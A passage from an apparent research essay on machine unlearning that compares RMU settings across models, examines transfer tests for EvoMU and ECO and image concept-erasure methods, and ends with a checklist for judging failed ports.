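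*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* reports this problem in practice. RMU's forget loss failed to converge when the activations were longer than c, which made the method less effective in middle and late layers. The paper also derives a formula for the best coefficient. It approximates the effect of the layers above the target layer by a matrix J and, leaving out a small error term, arrives at

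c = ( ‖J·h‖ / ‖J·u‖ ) · cos θ

where h is the average activation on forget text and θ is the angle between J·h and J·u. If h doubles in length, so does c. But the derivation finds the value of c that changes the later layers' output least, which is an odd goal for a method meant to disrupt that output. It supports scaling c with the activations without proving that this value produces the most forgetting.

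Other teams ended up with very different coefficients. For RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports searching values from 5 to 200 and choosing 50, with a learning rate of 0.0002. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that most settings either had no effect on Llama-3-8B or seriously harmed it. That search kept the default coefficient and chose layer 3, the earliest allowed, as we would expect if the coefficient was too small for later layers.

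However, activation size can't fully explain the differences in the coefficient. *REVS* (2024) used a modified RMU to delete social security numbers and email addresses. On Llama-3-8B, the chosen coefficient was 1 for the social security numbers and 1,000 for the email addresses, at the same layer. On GPT-J-6B, it was 1,000 for the social security numbers and 0.161 for the email addresses. The retain weight changed too, so these values partly reflect how it interacts with the coefficient.

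Two results give reason to doubt that the coefficient was the main fault in the ELM comparison. Ataee and Triantafillou also used a coefficient of 6.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, and their RMU worked. A coefficient that is too small should leave a model mostly unchanged, but the Llama-3-8B port lost 22 points on MMLU.

The learning rate is a more likely cause of the damage. The paper prints the three rates in the WMDP search as 5e6, 5e4 and 5e3 (5,000,000, 50,000 and 5,000). Training at such rates would ruin any model, so the minus signs are presumably missing and the real values were 0.000005, 0.0005 and 0.005. That leaves a 100-fold gap between the two lowest rates. The 0.0002 chosen for Llama-3-8B-Instruct falls in that gap, as does the 0.00022 that Yüce and colleagues chose for a Llama model of the same size on TOFU. Gandikota and colleagues selected 0.0005 for both Mistral and Llama-3-8B, which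 may have been high enough to cause the damage. Four runs on Llama-3-8B, combining a coefficient of 6.5 or 50 with a rate of 0.0002 or 0.0005, would largely settle whether the learning rate was the cause.

### RMU on eighteen other subjects

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, ran a much longer search for RMU settings on subjects outside WMDP. Their own method, EMBER, can be added to other methods. It edits a model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual pieces of words. They tested RMU with and without EMBER on 18 subjects, including Harry Potter, baseball, uranium and the Second World War. For each subject, they tried 144 settings of RMU, with coefficients from 30 to 1,000. They chose the best setting using 50 validation questions and tested it on 50 others. The search took about an hour per subject on one GPU, so a thorough search for a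 baseline need not take much computing time.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RMU alone lowered average accuracy on four-choice questions about the subjects from 84.4% to 22.8%, and MMLU accuracy from 65.0% to 62.2%. RMU is therefore not limited to hazardous science, and it probably worked on a fictional world, Harry Potter, too. In a repeat with five random seeds on five subjects, including Harry Potter, RMU's average accuracy was 23.0%. If Harry Potter had stayed at 51%, as in Gandikota and colleagues' test, the other four would have had to average 16%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The two studies used different models, training text and questions, so both results can be correct.

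RMU did reduce Llama's accuracy on neighbouring subjects, such as other fantasy novels, from 79.3% to 44.9% when the model had to write its own answers. This damage hardly showed in its MMLU score.

RMU was also less effective on a second model, even with the same number of settings. On Gemma-2-2B-it, it only lowered accuracy on the four-choice questions from 73.3% to 43.4%, while adding EMBER lowered it to 29.9%. But when Gemma had to write its answers, RMU alone lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 7.3%, so whether RMU fails on Gemma depends on the form of the question.

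Suslik and colleagues left another method, PISCES, out of their main results and reported its scores separately. PISCES aims to stop a model from producing the target knowledge in open-ended answers, and it does badly on multiple-choice questions. Reporting those scores separately avoids presenting a difference in purpose as a defect. Suslik and Geva had helped develop PISCES, so they had no reason to treat it harshly.

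### A transfer test without a port

Developers can avoid a bad port by testing their own method on new tasks. Batorski and Swoboda did this with EvoMU, their system for generating unlearning losses. They took the loss it found for removing 10 authors from TOFU and applied it to other tasks without changing the formula or its settings. The table compares this loss with the ones EvoMU found for each task separately.

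| Score | TOFU loss, unchanged | Loss found for the task | Retain-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology accuracy (lower is better) | 33% | 25% | none |
| MMLU accuracy after WMDP unlearning | 62% | 53% | none |
| MUSE news, forgotten passages reproduced | 42.2 | 18.6 | 20.8 |
| MUSE news, questions on forgotten articles | 64.2 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| MUSE news, questions on retained articles | 50.5 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
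| MUSE books, forgotten passages reproduced | 40.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| MUSE books, questions on forgotten text | 28.2 | 7.3 | 28.9 |
| MUSE books, questions on retained text | 46.8 | 53.6 | 74.5 |

The loss found for TOFU transferred well to WMDP. It lowered biology accuracy from 73% to about 33%, removing 83% of the accuracy above chance, and lowered MMLU accuracy from 65% to 62%. The loss found for WMDP brought biology accuracy down to chance but lowered MMLU accuracy by 12 points, so some developers would prefer the TOFU loss. The TOFU loss also worked on the version of TOFU that removes 20 authors, where model utility was 0.58 with either loss.

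On the MUSE news articles, the TOFU loss barely worked. The model still reproduced about twice as much of the forgotten text as the retain-only model. Its privacy score was −99.8, where 0 is ideal and a large negative value means an attacker can still recognise the forgotten articles. The results on the books were mixed. With the TOFU loss, the model's score on questions about the forgotten text almost matched the retain-only model's, while the loss found for the books pushed the score far below it. But the TOFU loss left too many passages intact and lowered the score on retained material from 67.0 to 46.8.

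Batorski and Swoboda attribute the poor MUSE results to the task, which involves long texts and tests for membership leakage. That is plausible, but the length of training may also have mattered. Each EvoMU loss comes with its own number of training passes, and a number that suits short answers about invented authors may be too small for news articles. The base model also changed between tasks. The test deliberately ruled out retuning, so it shows that this recipe doesn't transfer to MUSE unchanged, but the formula might still work there at another strength.

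### When the original success was too narrow

A failure on a new task can also reveal a problem with the original result. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined ECO, a method that trains a classifier to recognise queries about the forget set and then corrupts those queries' embeddings. For WMDP, ECO's developers trained the classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the forget corpus.

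The standard test software puts a sentence naming the topic before each question. Many MMLU topics have "college" in their names and the WMDP topics don't, so ECO's classifier could separate the two sets perfectly without considering the questions. When Thaker and colleagues, who examined the first version of the ECO paper, removed the introductory sentence, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. If someone had moved ECO to a new benchmark and seen it fail, they might still have ported it correctly.

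One deliberately trivial solution to TOFU is a filter that refuses whenever the question or answer contains the full name of a forgotten author. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forgotten questions and none of the retained ones. It would fail on any task where people refer to the target in other ways.

Another of their experiments exposed a weakness in RMU itself. They replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in WMDP's forget text. The original Zephyr model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, probably because the new option was easy to rule out. RMU's accuracy fell by 28 points across MMLU and by nearly 30 on college biology. Bad settings on an unfamiliar model can't explain this drop, because Zephyr was RMU's original base model.

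### Five image methods in five domains

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five methods for erasing concepts from image generators. The concepts were objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and brand logos. Concept Ablation (CA), Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and Mass Concept Erasure (MACE) ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Forget-Me-Not (FMN) ran on version 2.1. The table shows the percentage of images that did not contain the erased concept when the prompt named it.

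| Domain | SD 1.4 | CA | ESD | UCE | MACE | SD 2.1 | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 5.7 | 16.5 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 98.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Celebrities | 10.3 | 71.0 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 97.3 | 9.5 | 22.0 |
| Art styles | 32.2 | 86.4 | 98.3 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 47.5 | 76.2 |
| Unsafe content | 47.1 | 59.5 | 80.5 | 62.4 | 81.4 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| Brand logos | 57.3 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 89.8 | 57.2 | 75.8 |

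A method doesn't necessarily fail in a domain that its own paper didn't cover. Wei and colleagues also list the domains that each method's paper covered. The ESD and UCE papers didn't test celebrities, yet both methods did well on them. UCE scored slightly higher than MACE, whose developers had tested it on 100 celebrities. None of the papers on ESD, UCE, MACE and FMN covered logos. The raw logo scores look better than they should, because the unmodified SD 1.4 already leaves out the logo in 57% of images. Of the logos that it did draw, ESD, UCE and MACE removed between 76% and 85%.

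FMN had the worst result, erasing nothing when tested on objects. Its developers had also tested it on objects, but on fewer than ten, while Wei and colleagues used 79. Either FMN works only on certain objects or something was wrong with their set-up. Until someone finds out which, FMN's weak results in the other domains are poor evidence about the method.

A domain can also look familiar even though the original test covered little of it. UCE's paper included one category of unsafe content, while EMMA has seven. Across those seven, UCE scored only 15 points above the unmodified model. Even within a familiar domain, a new kind of prompt can cause failure. MACE erased objects in 98.6% of images when the prompt named them, but in only 70.5% when a long description replaced the name.

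### Checks to make before blaming the method

The checks below start with the cheapest. Each comes with the most that a researcher can claim if the investigation stops there.

1. **Score the unmodified base model on the new test.** If it is already near chance, there is nothing to remove. The claim is "this test can't measure forgetting in this model".
2. **Compare the method's purpose and inputs with the task.** If the method aims at something else, as PISCES does, the claim is "the method does not do this, and its developers did not intend it to".
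3. **Run the positive control on the original task.** If the port can't reproduce the published result, the claim is "this port failed". It says nothing about the method.
4. **Change the base model and the subject separately.** First run the port on the new model with the original subject. If it fails there, the claim is "the published settings do not carry over to this model", and the new subject isn't to blame.
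5. **Search the settings that depend on the model.** For RMU these are at least the coefficient, the learning rate and the layer. If the search stops too early, the claim is "the method failed at the settings tried", with their number and range.
6. **Repeat the best run with new seeds, another sample of forget text and another form of question.** If the result changes, the claim must name the condition, as in "fails on multiple-choice questions but not on written answers".

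If the method still fails after all six checks, the researcher can write that it does not remove this subject from this model without unacceptable side effects. To say that it works poorly on a class of subjects, they need the same result on several subjects and on models from at least two families.

RMU's Harry Potter result passes the first two checks but has no positive control. Gandikota and colleagues could have run one by training RMU on Zephyr with their own code and comparing its scores with the released model's 30.5% on biology and 57.5% on MMLU. Without that control, the result supports only the claim that one port of RMU, tried at 18 settings, left Llama-2-7B Chat with 51.0% accuracy on Harry Potter questions. EvoMU's failure on the news articles needs no port check but stops at the fifth step, so it is accurately described as "the loss found on TOFU fails on MUSE news without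 retuning". The "SARS-CoV-2" result comes from RMU's original model, so it directly supports the statement that RMU makes Zephyr much worse at ordinary questions when an answer option mentions the forgotten subject.
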